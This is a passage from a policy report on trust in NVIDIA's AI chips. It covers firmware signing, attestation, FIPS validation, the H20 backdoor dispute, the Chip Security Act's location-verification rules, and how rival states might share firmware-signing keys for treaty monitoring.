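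## Who must be trusted, and can the hardware be turned against its owner?

A regulator who seals every server in a data centre still has to trust the company that supplied the chips. NVIDIA designs the H100, controls how each chip gets its identity key and signs the firmware, so it could undermine the monitoring without physical access to the servers. The owner worries instead that a vendor with that much control might spy on him or switch his chips off.

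### What a verifier has to believe about the vendor

| Belief | Evidence an outsider can get | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The factory built the chip as designed | Microscope images of sample chips, if NVIDIA shares the layout | That the other chips match the samples |
| Nobody copied the identity key | An audit of the factory's procedures | That nobody made a copy the auditors missed |
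| NVIDIA signs firmware only when it should | Published manifests, an audit of the signing process, source code where it exists | That no secret signed release exists |
| Reference measurements and revocation answers are honest | A comparison of the answers that different verifiers receive | That NVIDIA has revoked every key it knows to be stolen |

The first belief extends to other companies because NVIDIA relies on outside manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. In questions sent to an NVIDIA witness, a U.S. lawmaker asked about back doors (hidden ways into a system) that foreign manufacturers might build into data-centre components (U.S. Congress, 2025).

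An audit can reduce the chance that someone copied the identity keys, but can't rule it out. Chips that generate their own secrets, as in the Caliptra subsystem, remove the easiest opportunity to copy the keys.

Secretly signed firmware is easier to detect. Suppose a government orders NVIDIA to sign a release, meant for one data centre, that halves every usage total. The release would pass secure boot, but NVIDIA would also have to show the verifier a matching manifest. If verifiers accepted only manifests in a public log that NVIDIA could add to but not edit, everyone could see that the release existed. They would still need the source code to find out what it did, and NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the GSP's firmware.

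NVIDIA could abuse revocation by leaving a stolen key valid to protect a cheating owner, or by revoking an honest owner's GPU certificate. The honest owner's GPU would keep working but fail attestation, and a company that releases its model only to approved machines would refuse to send it the key that decrypts the model. NVIDIA could therefore cut an owner off from some services even if the chip had no off-switch.

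### What FIPS validation covers

The US and Canadian governments run a programme, headed by NIST, that checks cryptographic products against FIPS 140-3, a standard for the parts of a device that hold keys and encrypt data. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 had passed at Level 2 (certificate 5446).

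The standard has four levels. For physical security, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence. Level 3 adds stronger enclosures or circuits that erase secrets when someone opens the device, and Level 4 adds protection against fault injection. A Level 2 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a device can resist an owner who has a laboratory and can practise on spare chips.

Validation gives an outsider evidence beyond NVIDIA's word that the tested module uses approved cryptography and handles its keys properly. It does not show that every later chip matches the tested one, that the factory kept no keys, that NVIDIA will refuse to sign deceptive firmware, or that a usage counter is accurate.

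A certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions. If NVIDIA fixes a flaw, the new release may need to go through the programme again, and a regulator who insisted on validated firmware could end up requiring the flawed version. The wait can be long. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), a page that tracks products in the queue, shows that a module for NVIDIA's Vera processor joined the list on 21 August 2026 and was still there at least 77 days later.

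A code audit, such as NCC Group's review of Caliptra, can look for mistakes that a standard test would miss. Like a certificate, an audit covers only one version of a product that the vendor keeps changing.

### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a Hopper GPU that NVIDIA had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

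Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology needed for tracking was already built into NVIDIA's chips. He planned a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that NVIDIA's GPUs contained any of these and argued that they never should, mainly because criminals and hostile states could find and use a secret control, whatever its original purpose. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption design from the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber accepted features such as remote wiping on a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

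This is a good argument against a hidden off-switch, but a weaker one against a documented location report that cannot stop the chip, which is what most supporters of location checks now ask for. They argue that BIS, the US export-control agency, cannot follow smuggled chips through long supply chains with its current resources. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls a crackdown under those conditions "almost impossible".

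The two sides also disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the requirements, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. It also objects to the industry's demand for testing at global scale before any requirement takes effect, because testing at that scale would require deploying the technology first.

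NVIDIA's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. Foster said they had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Even if his account is right, it does not contradict Reber's denial, because NVIDIA could know how to build a location check without having hidden one in its chips.

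Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the check could distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one building from the next.

### Reporting tools, mandatory reports and off-switches

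Much of the H20 argument treated tracking and remote shutdown as one thing. They give the vendor very different amounts of power:

| | Customer-installed tool | Mandatory signed report | Remote off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Fleet Intelligence at its launch | A signed usage record that a treaty requires | A chip that stops without a new licence |
| Who decides whether it runs? | The owner | The regulator or treaty body | Whoever issues the licences |
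| Can it stop the chip? | No | No | Yes |
| Main risk to the owner | The vendor learns about his machines | A rival learns about his work | He loses his machines during a dispute |

Fleet Intelligence has already gone from voluntary to mandatory for foreign neoclouds. Mandatory reporting would in turn become an off-switch if a chip's next licence depended on the report.

Firmware updates make this harder to rule out. Because the H100 accepts any firmware with NVIDIA's signature, NVIDIA could probably add a licence check in a later release. A suspicious owner could keep the old release but would miss the security fixes in the new one. So even if Reber's statement is true of today's firmware, a foreign government also has to consider what NVIDIA might later choose, or be ordered, to sign.

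### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on location checks, was not yet law in early December 2026. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and negotiators had not released its final text. As of 11 November, the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

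*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out a detailed version of the bill from June. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, is one of the bill's sponsors. Eastland's sources say negotiators made few changes to the bills, but the final wording may still differ from Huizenga's.

His text gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be any of these:

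- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another company that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip exchanges messages with a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- another method that Commerce finds convincing.

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not attestation in the technical sense, because no chip has to sign them.

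None of the listed options requires new hardware. The Act explicitly does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, nor to require kill switches or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Act therefore does not order an off-switch, but a buyer in Beijing would probably notice that it does not clearly forbid one either, and that another clause preserves Commerce's powers under other laws.

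The text also doesn't specify how secure the software must be. A location program on the owner's server would have the same weaknesses as other telemetry there, unless the chip signed the timed reply itself. Commerce may require companies to report failed checks and evidence of tampering to BIS, but a successful forgery would produce neither.

Within two years, Commerce must study possible stronger mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. It could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises this timetable and points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects to "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The wording would still allow Commerce to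 send inspectors without notice.

Opponents think even these requirements go too far. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an essay by a former congressman, compares them with the strict satellite export rules he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will likewise turn to China, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. China was already trying to replace American chips, so it is hard to know how many sales American companies would lose because of a location check. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce can waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without them.

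A separate Commerce rule already depends on who uses a chip as well as where it is. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms based in China. An operator can also need one if it starts using chips it already has to serve such a firm (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A location check cannot enforce this rule, because a GPU in Malaysia can serve a customer in Shenzhen without moving. An attestation report does not name the customer either, so officials would need the operator's records.

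The AI OVERWATCH Act, another of the bills in the defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither this bill nor Huizenga's text specifically requires a chip to count its operations or sign a record of its use.

### When rival states rely on the same chips

Suppose the US and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and both have data centres full of NVIDIA GPUs. Chinese inspectors would receive reports from American machines whose vendor is subject to American law. If Washington ordered NVIDIA to sign firmware that under-reported training, those reports could still pass every check. American inspectors could trust reports from Chinese machines more, because the owners there do not control NVIDIA's keys. But China would fear that NVIDIA might use the same keys to install an off-switch.

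Leaving the keys with NVIDIA would be quickest, since the chips already work that way. NVIDIA could answer China's objection by pointing out that it would lose foreign customers if anyone caught it cheating, and that a public log would expose unusual firmware. These arguments might satisfy a commercial customer, but they are less convincing for a treaty, because a government might care more about a secret training run than about NVIDIA's sales, and the log would not reveal a hidden circuit.

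The two states could instead share the power to sign firmware. An RSA signature is the file's hash raised to a secret power d, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a public number N. If one state holds d₁ and the other holds d₂, and the two add up to d, then

H^d₁ × H^d₂ = H^d (remainder after dividing by N)

In a very small example, N is 33, d is 7 and the hash is 2. The US holds 3 and calculates 2³ = 8. China holds 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the results gives 128, and the remainder when this is divided by 33 is the complete signature, 29. The chip checks it with a public power, here 3. The remainder of 29³ divided by 33 is 2, which matches the hash, while 8 or 16 alone would fail the check.

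The chip performs an ordinary signature check, so its boot ROM needs no new method. But splitting NVIDIA's existing key would achieve little, because NVIDIA has already held the whole key. The states would need new chips with a new key, which they would have to create jointly so that nobody ever had both parts.

Joint signing lets either state block an urgent repair. If researchers found a flaw that exposed models in American data centres, China could delay the fix by refusing to sign. Letting any three of five parties sign would remove that veto, but three parties could then impose firmware on a state that objected. It would be better to require joint signatures only for the small program that meters the chip, and let NVIDIA repair everything else. This works only if the meter runs on a separate processor that the other firmware cannot alter.

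Owner-controlled signing addresses the fear of an off-switch more directly, because the owner can reject any firmware he distrusts. But if the chip required only his signature, he could install metering firmware that halved every total. Caliptra prevents this for its own firmware by requiring two signatures, so the owner can refuse a release but cannot install one he wrote himself. He could still refuse an update that fixes a flaw he is exploiting. The other state could respond by setting a deadline, after which it would reject reports from old versions and treat the chips as unmonitored.

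None of these arrangements for signing firmware protects against a secret circuit or a copied identity key. To guard against those, the two states would need a design that both could inspect, which is also the aim of the open guarantee processor in flexHEG. Each state could have its own engineers read the design, build the firmware from source and supervise the creation of the keys, including a second identity key like Caliptra's in case the vendor had copied the first.

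Inspection could also help an attacker. Engineers who study a design to check it for backdoors may find flaws and disclose them only to their own government. But secrecy would not remove those flaws, and a state with enough money could take apart a chip whose design is secret. Keeping the security processor small would leave fewer flaws to find, and putting it on a separate chip would let NVIDIA keep most of the GPU's design secret.

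The states would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design. Each could examine chips under a microscope, choosing them at random after delivery so that the vendor could not prepare clean samples. A state that wanted to hide a run on 2,000 of 100,000 GPUs would need altered security chips in all 2,000. An inspector who destroyed 200 randomly chosen chips would have a less than 2 per cent chance of missing every altered one, assuming he could recognise an altered chip. Destroying 200 whole GPUs would cost millions of dollars, which is another reason to put the security processor on a cheap chip of its own.
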